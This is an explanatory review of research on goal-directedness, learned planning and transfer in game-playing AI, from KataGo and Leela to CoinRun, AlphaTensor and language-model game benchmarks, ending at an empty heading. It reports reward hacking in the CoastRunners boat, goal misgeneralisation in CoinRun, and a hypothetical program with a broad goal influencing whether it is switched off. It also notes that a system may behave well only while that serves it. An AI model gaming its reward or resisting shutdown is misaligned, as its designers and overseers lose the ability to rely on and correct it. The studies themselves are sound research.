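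Suppose a move would gain KataGo ten points and raise f by 0.3. With c = 0.4, the gain is worth 0.12. One percentage point of winning probability is worth 0.02, since a win and a loss are 2 apart, so KataGo would choose the move even if it lowered its chance of winning by up to six percentage points. A program that maximized only its chance of winning wouldn't trade away any of that chance for points. When such a program is far ahead, many moves leave it almost certain to win, and nothing in its goal favors the ones that keep its points. KataGo's goal does favor them, although KataGo would still give up points for a large enough increase in its chance of winning.

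The score term was meant to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. It may also partly explain why KataGo didn't take desperate risks when it was behind against Shin Jin-seo, since it gives a narrow loss a higher value than a heavy one. This assumes that the version he played still used the term.

In a close game, the move that gains the most points is often also the move that most improves the chance of winning, so programs with these two objectives may play alike. Even a long record of wins is therefore poor evidence of which objective a program has. To tell the programs apart, we have to find positions where the two objectives lead to different moves, such as those where one side has a large lead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly argues that good behaviour becomes weaker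 evidence of good objectives as AI systems improve, because a system with other objectives may behave well when doing so is useful to it.

The goal that best predicts a program's behaviour can differ from the one its designer specified. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best policy for a grid in which any of four squares counted as the goal. That goal scored 18.9 natural-log units as a predictor of the policy's moves, but when they searched for the goal that predicted the moves best, they found one that scored 35.4. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its route more precisely. Evidence from inside a network may help when its behaviour fits several goals.

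### Consciousness, competence and breadth

None of the four definitions requires a system to be conscious. Dennett wrote that we successfully treat chess computers as intentional systems regardless of whether they are conscious, what they are made of or where they came from. Evidence that AlphaZero is goal-directed is therefore not evidence that it is conscious.

Competence is harder to separate from goal-directedness. A beginner who tries as hard as possible to win but chooses the better of two moves only 55% of the time would have a MEG score of about 0.007 bits per decision, almost the same as someone choosing at random. So we can't tell from a low score whether a player lacks the goal or the ability. An expert who played to lose, on the other hand, would get a high score, because MEG counts avoiding a goal the same way as pursuing it.

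A goal's breadth depends on which outcomes count toward it, which actions the system can consider, and how far ahead the system plans. AlphaZero's goal is narrow in all three respects. Its value function estimates the result of the current game, its only options are legal moves, and nothing after the final position counts. Its search can't represent the opponent's tiredness or the computer's power supply, so it can't plan to affect them. A program that aimed to win as many games as possible over the next year would have a broader goal, and influencing whom it played and whether anyone switched it off might help it achieve that goal.

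Breadth is different from difficulty. Beating the world's best Go player is an extremely difficult but narrow goal. Keeping a house tidy is much easier, yet it involves more kinds of action and has no definite end. A program with a narrow goal can also score very highly on MEG. Dennett made a related point when he called the chess computer's rationality "pinched and artificial" because, unlike any person or animal, it is only a machine for playing chess.

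### Effort in language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate goal-directedness from competence by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀),

where R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R_c is the best average result possible with the model's abilities. A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of them, even if it does the task badly.

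In one of their tasks, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement contained a random error. With five blocks to choose from, choosing two at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres, and always choosing the two tallest gives 17.5. Suppose a model can estimate heights well enough to average 17 but actually averages 16.5. Its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

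To estimate R_c, the researchers asked each model only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. Other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of similar height, building the towers despite random disturbances and distracting text, and doing all of this without knowing the heights beforehand.

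The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though they seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was only part of the task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without taking any more.

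Goal-directedness also differed from ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something fairly stable about each model. Everitt and colleagues found that the length of the text the models had to process didn't explain the drop in performance. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it", but still performed well below what its abilities allowed.

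The method assumes that models do their best on the short tasks that measure their abilities. If a model makes little effort on these tasks too, R_c will be too low and its goal-directedness will look too high. A model may also fail to combine its abilities because it plans poorly, although Everitt and colleagues report that the models nearly always had the right general approach.

The scores also measure only how fully a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, which would discourage repeated measurements, so a low score could reflect a competing goal rather than a lack of goals. The study covered only block-stacking tasks, and the researchers left out reasoning models because they often invented the results of their own actions. The findings may not apply to more capable models released since.

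## What game-playing networks have learned to plan and pursue

A program with a search algorithm looks ahead because its programmers wrote it that way, but a policy network has no such instructions. It might recognise patterns that usually call for a certain move, or it might have learned to work out what would happen next. It might also pursue what its designers rewarded, or something that merely coincided with the reward in training. Good play alone doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, so researchers have looked for plans inside networks and altered games to find out what the networks pursue.

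### Reading a network's activations

Each layer of a network produces numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict something from these activations, such as whether the king is safe. If the probe does well on new positions, the activations contain that information in a form that is easy to extract.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath and colleagues found that probes could predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. Probes began to detect many of these concepts around the time in training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing fastest. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players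 lack, and asked four of the world's top grandmasters to study positions that illustrated them.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. The probe may even be computing the information itself, since a piece count, for example, can be computed from a plain copy of the board. Researchers check for this by training the same kind of probe on the raw board or on a network with random weights. To find out whether the information affects the choice of move, they have to change the activations and see whether the move changes too, which is called a causal intervention.

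### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that uses AlphaZero's method. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the program's policy network without search. On its own, the network still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can look for information about a move in the activations for the squares that move involves.

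The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that each had a single winning move, and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker one didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as a move. If the network looks ahead, its activations should contain some trace of the rook's move before anyone has moved.

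Given the square of the first move, a probe predicted the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with only 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced the activations on one square in one layer with those from the altered position. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gave it. Replacing the activations on the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to about 13%. Excluding that square, the first move's destination and the altered square, the most influential square in each puzzle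 lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

They also found an attention head that seems to carry information from the destination of the third move back to that of the first. When they set the number controlling that link to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers all at once to zero had much less effect.

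This is good evidence that the network uses information about a future move in these puzzles. It doesn't show how the network finds that move. It also doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games, because the researchers chose positions that were hard to judge without looking ahead. In 83% of the puzzles they kept, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the other 17%. Interfering with the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, which is a little odd because a minimax search depends on that reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may have been obvious.

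They tested only one line of play per puzzle. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was faint. He also tested 609 positions in which the network was split between two good moves. Interfering with the third move of one line often raised the probability of starting the other, as we would expect if the network compares the two lines. But the network used different attention heads depending on whether a checkmate was coming and which squares the moves shared. This looks more like a set of specialised routines than one general search, and Cruz acknowledges he can't tell whether the behaviour is "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching".

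### When the network overrides its own solution

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the final stage of Leela's policy network to the activations after each layer, to see which move it would have chosen if it had stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some earlier layer preferred the right move but the full network chose a wrong one. Probes still predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved, and interventions had similar but somewhat smaller effects. The look-ahead had apparently worked, but later processing replaced the right move with a wrong one.

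Most of these puzzles (87.3%) involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned a general preference for safety. When they adjusted the activations in a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a separate set of puzzles, the same adjustment also let it solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. The first result supports their explanation, but perhaps less strongly than it appears to, because puzzles tend to reward aggression and part of the gain may come from making the network more aggressive in general.

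The later layers usually help, and a version that stopped one layer early would play about 600 Elo points worse. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports a related pattern in an eight-layer network with adjustable playing strength, where deeper layers matter more for knight forks as the strength setting rises.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks a newer Leela network's activations into thousands of simpler features, many of which correspond to things a chess player would recognise. In one position, the network gave another move a higher probability (35.8%) than an immediate checkmate (28.8%). The paper traces this mistake to features that put too much weight on defence around one pawn. This is a single position, but the result fits Sandmann and colleagues'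 explanation.

A program's written plan can also be a poor guide to how it chose its move. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning on tic-tac-toe. The model wrote a sensible plan that covered the opponent's reply and then played the best move, but it miscounted the pieces on the board in the same text.

### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play on an 8×8 grid with four boxes. The network processed the board three times before each action, but it had no search algorithm and no separate model of the game like MuZero's.

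The researchers count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the player would next enter it and which way a box would next leave it, if at all. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions joined up into routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before acting, the predicted routes became more accurate, which suggests it was still improving its plan.

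Bush and colleagues also used the probes to change the network's plan. A probe scores each direction as w·g, where g is the list of activations for a square and w is that direction's list of weights, and predicts the direction with the highest score. Adding w to g raises that direction's score by ‖w‖², so it should make the network act as if it had planned to go that way. The researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with two such routes for a box, then tried to make the network choose the long route. Changing the last layer worked 98.8% of the time for the player's route and 80.6% for the box's, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% when they added random weights of similar size. In the first layer, the box intervention worked only 56.2% of the time.

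The evidence that the network uses a plan is stronger here than in the chess experiments. Interfering with Leela's activations mostly made the right move less likely, which many kinds of damage could do. In this case, the researchers inserted a different plan into the network, and it usually carried out that plan.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker, since it came from examples in which the network replaced a route that wouldn't work with a better one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered a Sokoban network and found a mechanism that could explain such changes. This network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets an alternative develop.

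Sokoban is a favourable case because the whole board is visible, every push has a predictable effect, and the network's layout matches the grid. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a different kind of network. But they consider it an open question whether a generic program can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### The coin at the end of the level

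CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program on many different levels, rewarding it only for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

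This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions. Langosco and colleagues distinguished it from a loss of skill using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward but a goal still explains its behaviour better than a mechanical rule does. In a small grid world, a policy that went to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being an agent, while one that got lost had a probability of about 7%.

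A character running to the right will pick up some coins by accident, so it is hard to tell how often the program ignores the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment, reports that the trained program got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline program in 55.50%. If the baseline shows how often players get the coin without trying, the trained program got it in only about 8% of the levels where a player had to seek it (3.63 of 44.5 percentage points). Even that small advantage may come from the trained program being better at staying alive.

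The program's policy and value function had also learned different things. The value function gave its highest estimates at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. A policy that pursued those high estimates would have stopped the character at the wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the character ran through it all 114 times it got there. What we call the program's goal therefore depends on whether we examine its policy or its value function.

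In another of their games, the program earned its reward by opening chests with keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to collect every key. When keys outnumbered chests, it still went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use, because it had learned to pursue keys for their own sake.

More varied training largely fixed the coin problem. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels helped greatly. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that a program could find coins anywhere in a level after training with them spread over only the rightmost fifth. But this fix requires designers to notice which two things always occur together in training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for ways to use a program's training history to predict what it will pursue, so far with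 simple programs that learn to seek one or two objects. These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but not how common it is in larger systems.

### When the reward itself is wrong

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained to maximize its score. The developers had assumed the score would reflect progress in the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared, without finishing the race. Its boat repeatedly caught fire and crashed into others, but its scores averaged 20% higher than those of human players.

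The boat's circling is an example of specification gaming. DeepMind (2020) explains it as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of giving a program extra rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Here the extra rewards changed which policy was best. The boat earned a high reward for behaviour nobody wanted, while the CoinRun program failed to earn a reward that correctly described what its designers wanted. Correcting the score would fix the boat race, but CoinRun's reward needed no correction, and more varied courses wouldn't help the boat if circling still earned more reward than racing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction for general-purpose AI, under the names goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation.

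### Why board games hide the difference

Chess and Go mostly avoid the CoastRunners problem because the reward is for winning, which is what the designers want. Networks trained on these games could still have the CoinRun problem, but ordinary games wouldn't reveal it. The rules for winning are the same in training and in matches, so whatever went with winning in training nearly always goes with it later. A chess network that pursued safe kings and extra pieces, and reached checkmate only because such play tends to lead to it, might have almost the same record as one that pursued checkmate itself.

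A fairer chess version of the CoinRun test would keep the rules and use positions where the usual signs of a good position favor a move other than the winning one. Changing the rules for winning wouldn't be equivalent, because the CoinRun program's input showed where the coin had gone, but the chess board wouldn't show the new rule.

The puzzles that Leela's network solved and then got wrong are close to such a test. In 45.6% of them, the correct line ended in checkmate, but the network tended to favor safer moves. Its training objective didn't cause these errors, since the search that supplies its training targets would have given the right move 93.1% of the visits on average. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the right move than after the one it chose, so its policy and value function disagreed, as they did in CoinRun.

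This may be goal misgeneralisation, but it could also be ordinary error in rare positions. Missing a sacrifice doesn't show that a network pursues safety over victory, especially if it then wins another way. The full Leela program finds the right moves with enough search.

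## What has carried over from games to real-world tasks

Google DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero* describes the two programs as "powerful, general AI systems". Whether they are general depends on what we expect to carry over from one task to another. An algorithm carries over if the same training method works on a new task, starting with an untrained network. A trained network carries over if the weights it learned on one task give it a head start on another. A skill carries over if practice at one task makes a system better at another it never practised.

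AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with the same algorithm but trained a separate network for each game. Its success is good evidence that an algorithm can carry over from one game to another, but not that a trained network or its skills can. Claims that game research leads to real-world abilities are usually about algorithms, but readers can easily take them to mean that a program good at Go will also be good at planning in general.

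### Turning mathematics into a game

Neural networks and scientific programs often multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices the usual way takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 Strassen published a way that takes seven. The advantage grows with the size of the matrices, because we can split a large matrix into four blocks, treat the blocks as the entries of a 2×2 matrix, then split each block again. After ten splits, the usual method takes 8^10 (about 1.07 billion) multiplications and Strassen's takes 7^10 (about 280 million).

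Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such shortcuts into a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional grid of numbers, T, which records which products of entries belong in which part of the answer. On each move, the player chooses three lists of small whole numbers, u, v and w, and the board changes from T to

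T − u⊗v⊗w,

where the entry of u⊗v⊗w at position (i, j, k) is u(i) × v(j) × w(k). Each move stands for one multiplication. The lists u and v give the combinations of entries to multiply, and w gives the places in the answer where the product belongs. Once the board contains only zeros, the moves together form a correct method. Every move costs a point, so Strassen's method scores −7 and the usual one −8.

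Their program, AlphaTensor, plays this game with a version of AlphaZero's search and training. It found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 when Strassen's method is applied twice, but the new method works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the lowest known number of multiplications for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76.

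Fewer multiplications don't always mean a faster program, so the team also tried adding the measured running time to the score. For each of two kinds of chip, AlphaTensor then found methods that ran faster than Strassen's despite using more additions. The methods it found for one chip did less well on the other.

AlphaZero's algorithm needed considerable changes to achieve this. The game can have more than 10^12 possible moves, so the network proposes a sample of moves instead of rating all of them. The team also gave the network five million solved puzzles to imitate. These were easy to make because multiplying out a random list of moves produces a board whose solution is already known. Training on both the puzzles and the real problem worked much better than training on either alone.

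The changes also took advantage of the fact that discovery, unlike match play, needs only one excellent game. AlphaTensor's search therefore favours moves that might lead to an exceptional result over moves with a good average. Anyone can then check the method it found and use it without the network. Blind spots like KataGo's can still make the program miss a discovery, but they matter much less here because checking would catch any incorrect method.

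Two later DeepMind projects have the same advantage. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) turned the search for a better sorting routine into a single-player game, and the program that played it, AlphaDev, found previously unknown routines. Computers run basic routines like these trillions of times a day, so even a small gain in speed could be useful.

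In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) present AlphaProof as inspired by AlphaZero. The system works on mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean, which provides the rules, the simulator and the score. Lean determines whether a step is valid, works out what remains to be proved, and confirms when the proof is complete. It can't check whether the formal statement means what a mathematician intended, so someone still has to review the translation.

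### Compressing video

Video software must set how much detail to keep in each frame. If it uses too much of the file's size limit on a quiet opening, little will remain for the action at the end. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a game in which each move sets the compression level of one frame, from 0 to 255. The encoder, the program that compresses the video, serves as the simulator.

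The score was harder to define, because some videos are much easier to compress than others. The team therefore compared each attempt with a running average of the program's past results for the same video and size limit. If the past results and the latest attempt both met the limit, the program scored +1 for better picture quality than its average and −1 for worse. If either exceeded the limit, the score depended on whether the latest attempt exceeded it by less or more than the past results had.

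On 3,062 five-second clips, the program needed 4.72% less data on average than the standard method for the same picture quality, and a variant needed 6.28% less. It exceeded the size limit in 20% of cases, compared with 64% for the standard method. To save time in these tests, the program used its policy network without search.

These savings depend on measuring quality by PSNR, the measure also used in training, which is based on the average squared error in the pixels. With VMAF, a measure meant to reflect what viewers perceive, the savings fell to 0.53% and 1.88%. The program had learned to do well on PSNR, and only part of that improvement was in what people would notice.

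This is the clearest case of a game-playing algorithm in everyday use. According to The Decoder, DeepMind said that the system was already compressing some YouTube videos, saving 4% on average. Anton Zhernov, one of the developers, told Fortune (2022) that the project was "one tiny step into the real world". Google DeepMind (2023) repeated the 4% figure, which is the company's own, and said it had extended the work to deciding how to group frames.

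### Racing a real drone

A simulated drone never flies exactly like a real one, whereas an encoder behaves the same way in training and in use. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues had to deal with the difference between simulated and real flight when they built Swift, a program that races a drone through a series of square gates using only its onboard sensors and computer (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023).

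Swift's policy is a small network that sets the drone's thrust and its rotation about three axes. It learned in a simulator by an ordinary policy gradient method, with no search and no opponent. Most of the reward came from progress, calculated as

λ × (d(t−1) − d(t)),

where d(t) is the distance to the next gate at step t and λ is a constant. A drone that turned back would lose the reward it had just gained, so it couldn't profit from going in circles as the boat in CoastRunners did. The program also gained reward for keeping the next gate in view and for flying smoothly, and lost reward for crashing.

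The first stage of training used 100 million simulated steps and took 50 minutes on one workstation. The team then flew the real drone around the track for about 50 seconds, measured how its motion and position estimates differed from the simulation, and added those differences to the simulator. After further training in the updated simulator, the network could race on the real track. The trained network carried over, but only from a simulated version of the task to the physical one.

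The correction seems to have been essential. The team compared Swift with three other methods in simulation. Under ideal conditions, all four completed the track, and a conventional method that follows a precomputed path was fastest. With realistic errors in either the drone's motion or its position estimates, none of the other three could finish a lap. They improved when the team gave them the same data about position errors, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

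Swift raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track.

| Opponent | Swift won | Swift lost |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 5 | 4 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 4 | 3 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 6 | 3 |

Swift won 15 of its 25 races against the human champions. An equally matched pilot would win at least that many about 21% of the time, so the races show that Swift was about as good as the champions but not that it was better. Its fastest race, half a second faster than the best human time, is stronger evidence of its speed. Eight of its ten losses involved a collision with a gate or the other drone. Swift didn't take its opponent into account, so it couldn't slow down to protect a lead as the human pilots did.

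Swift also reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, and could sense its own acceleration, which someone flying by video can't. But the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often. Swift wasn't trained to recover from a crash, and a change in lighting could make it fail, while the pilots could cope with both.

### Whether networks and skills carry over

AlphaTensor provides some evidence that a network can use what it learns on one problem in closely related ones. Fawzi and colleagues trained a single network on matrices of many sizes, and it did better than networks trained on only one size each. But the different sizes are versions of one game, with the same kind of board and moves.

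Language models allow a more ambitious test, because the same model can play a game and answer mathematics questions. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained several models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move and received a reward only for the final result.

Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so a win by the first player is weaker evidence of good play. Liu and colleagues therefore subtracted the average result for each role in each game from the player's actual result. If the first player averages +0.4, a win (+1) counts as +0.6 and a draw (0) as −0.4. Without this adjustment, the models almost stopped writing out their reasoning.

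The researchers then gave the models six mathematics tests and two tests of wider academic knowledge, none of which was part of the game training. As a control, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games that a larger model had played.

| Model | Average before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
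| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

These results are surprisingly good for such simple games. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the first model's average to 43.4%. Training against an opponent that moved at random didn't help, which suggests that not just any reward would have produced the gain. Training against a fixed language model helped at first, but the improvement then levelled off.

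However, the three models that gained 8 points or more were base models, which hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions. In one comparison, the base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a program that moved at random won 24.5%. The base model probably often failed to give a usable move. Self-play may have taught the base models to work through a problem and finish with an answer in the right form, which would help on almost any test. The model that had already been trained on reasoning gained only 1.4 points, and the one that could already follow instructions gained 2.0. For the two Qwen base models, imitation also produced more than half of the improvement.

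Liu and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, that the models learned habits of reasoning in the games and used them in mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in both. Late in training, the models divided problems into cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions, but they calculated expected values in 78% of the games and only 28% of the solutions. Mathematics texts also teach dividing problems into cases, so the similar figures for that habit don't show that it came from the games.

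The study also claims that different games teach different skills, but the evidence is mixed. In Pig Dice, a game of chance, a model trained only on poker won 91.7% of its games against two other models, one trained on tic-tac-toe and one on negotiation. The negotiation model won 1.1%. But all three won between 97% and 99% of their games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the difference may have more to do with how they play each other than with how well they handle probability.

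Improvement at games is also much easier to show than transfer to other tasks. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on six games and raised its average win rate by about 30%, reaching 54.76% against GPT-4. Those figures come from the same six games, so they don't show whether the model improved at anything else.

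### What made games tractable

Board games have known rules, simulations that take little compute, a clear score, short episodes and a fixed set of actions. The table shows how well five tasks meet these conditions. The entries are judgments about typical cases, and a very simple negotiation or business would meet the conditions better.

| Condition | Go | Theorem proving in Lean | Drone racing | Negotiation | Running a business |
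|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known rules | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Cheap, accurate simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes, after correction | No | No |
| Clear score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Short episodes | Yes | Varies | Yes | Often | No |
| Fixed set of actions | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |

Some of these conditions seem to matter more than others. AlphaTensor worked despite an enormous number of possible moves, and Swift worked despite an inaccurate first simulator. MuZero compressed video without a formula for how the encoder would respond. David Silver of DeepMind was referring to this ability when he said in the BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube* that, in the real world, "no-one gives us a rulebook for how it works".

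But all of these programs could practise on an enormous scale at little cost and get a reliable score. MuZero can learn a substitute for the rules only if it has somewhere to practise. An encoder can compress the same video a thousand times, but a company can't test strategies that freely because a bad one could bankrupt it. Profit is also an incomplete score, since a company can raise this year's profit in ways that damage the business later.

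The psychologist Robin Hogarth made a similar distinction about how people learn from experience. In a "kind" learning environment, feedback is quick and accurate, and the situations people learn from resemble the ones they will face later. In a "wicked" environment, feedback is late, missing or misleading, or later situations differ from the ones people learned from. For example, a manager never finds out how well rejected applicants would have done the job.

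Go is a very kind learning environment. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a program can train for a board game in "an exact replica of the testing conditions". The replica covers the rules and the board but not the opponent, as the loop attack on KataGo showed. In drone racing, 50 seconds of flight data made the simulator similar enough to the real track, but only while the track looked the same. Negotiation and business are more wicked, because other people adapt to what a program does and the results may take years to appear.

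Language models don't have to learn real-world tasks entirely by practice, because they start with what people have written about those tasks. That might let them work in environments where feedback is too sparse or misleading for a program like AlphaZero to learn from, but success at board games would be little evidence that they can.

### Promised uses of poker and Stratego programs

When Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, Scientific American listed cybersecurity, financial trading, business negotiations and pricing as possible applications. Tuomas Sandholm, one of its creators, suggested that similar AI could help candidates in the 2020 US presidential primaries decide how much to spend on advertising in each state. He had also founded three start-ups that might use the technology to serve business and military clients. Facebook, which had helped develop Pluribus, had no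 immediate plans for the poker program itself.

These were predictions, whereas DeepMind said its video system was already in use. Companies and armed forces have reasons to keep such work private, so the methods could have been used without any public results. But a win at poker doesn't prove that they work in a market or a military conflict.

Sokota and colleagues are more precise about what their Stratego program makes possible. They mention financial markets, military conflict and negotiation as settings with hidden information, but claim only that practical AI is now within reach for many strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Their own simulator updates the game state millions of times a second and follows Stratego's rules exactly.

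Many of the applications predicted earlier don't meet that condition. A simulator for pricing would have to predict how customers and competitors respond to a new price, and one for negotiation would have to predict what people will believe and accept. Self-play alone can't supply this information. Cicero's developers could use records of human games, all played under the same rules, but few real negotiations leave records like that.

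## General-purpose language models at games and at open-ended tasks

Developers train general-purpose language models on text that includes many chess games and poker guides, but don't build them specifically to play games. The models that do best at programming or mathematics have been much weaker at chess than those results would lead one to expect, which suggests that playing chess well takes somewhat different abilities. Language models' results at unfamiliar games have improved very quickly, but depend heavily on how researchers run the test.

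### Game Arena

In 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena, where language models play games against each other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* said that every pair of models would play over a hundred chess games, but the organisers' description of the first ranking, which Chessdom quotes, gives the number as 40 or more. The models worked only from text, without tools or any check that their moves were legal.

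Forty games are too few to separate two similar players. If they split the games evenly with no draws, the 95% range for their rating difference is about 110 Elo points either way, compared with about 70 after 100 games. Each model's overall rating is more reliable because it also uses games against the other models. OpenAI's o3 won the exhibition tournament that accompanied the launch. According to one announcement of the event, reproduced in Chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, the models played "not very well atm".

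By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top chess ratings, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). Google also added two games with hidden information: two-player no-limit hold'em, the game Libratus won in 2017, and Werewolf, in which villagers talk and vote to find the werewolves among them while the werewolves lie to avoid discovery. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that the two Gemini models led every ranking. Kelly claimed this only for chess and Werewolf, and the final poker ranking was due two days after Kelly's post.

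These rankings compare language models mainly with one another, so ranking first doesn't imply expert-level play. This matters most in poker, where a model could rank first by taking chips from opponents who fold too often and still be very easy to exploit. Kelly also writes that the models play chess by pattern recognition and intuition, as people do, and cites their written reasoning about king safety and pawn structure. The tic-tac-toe model showed that such reasoning is weak evidence of how a model chooses its moves.

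### Chess ratings and illegal moves

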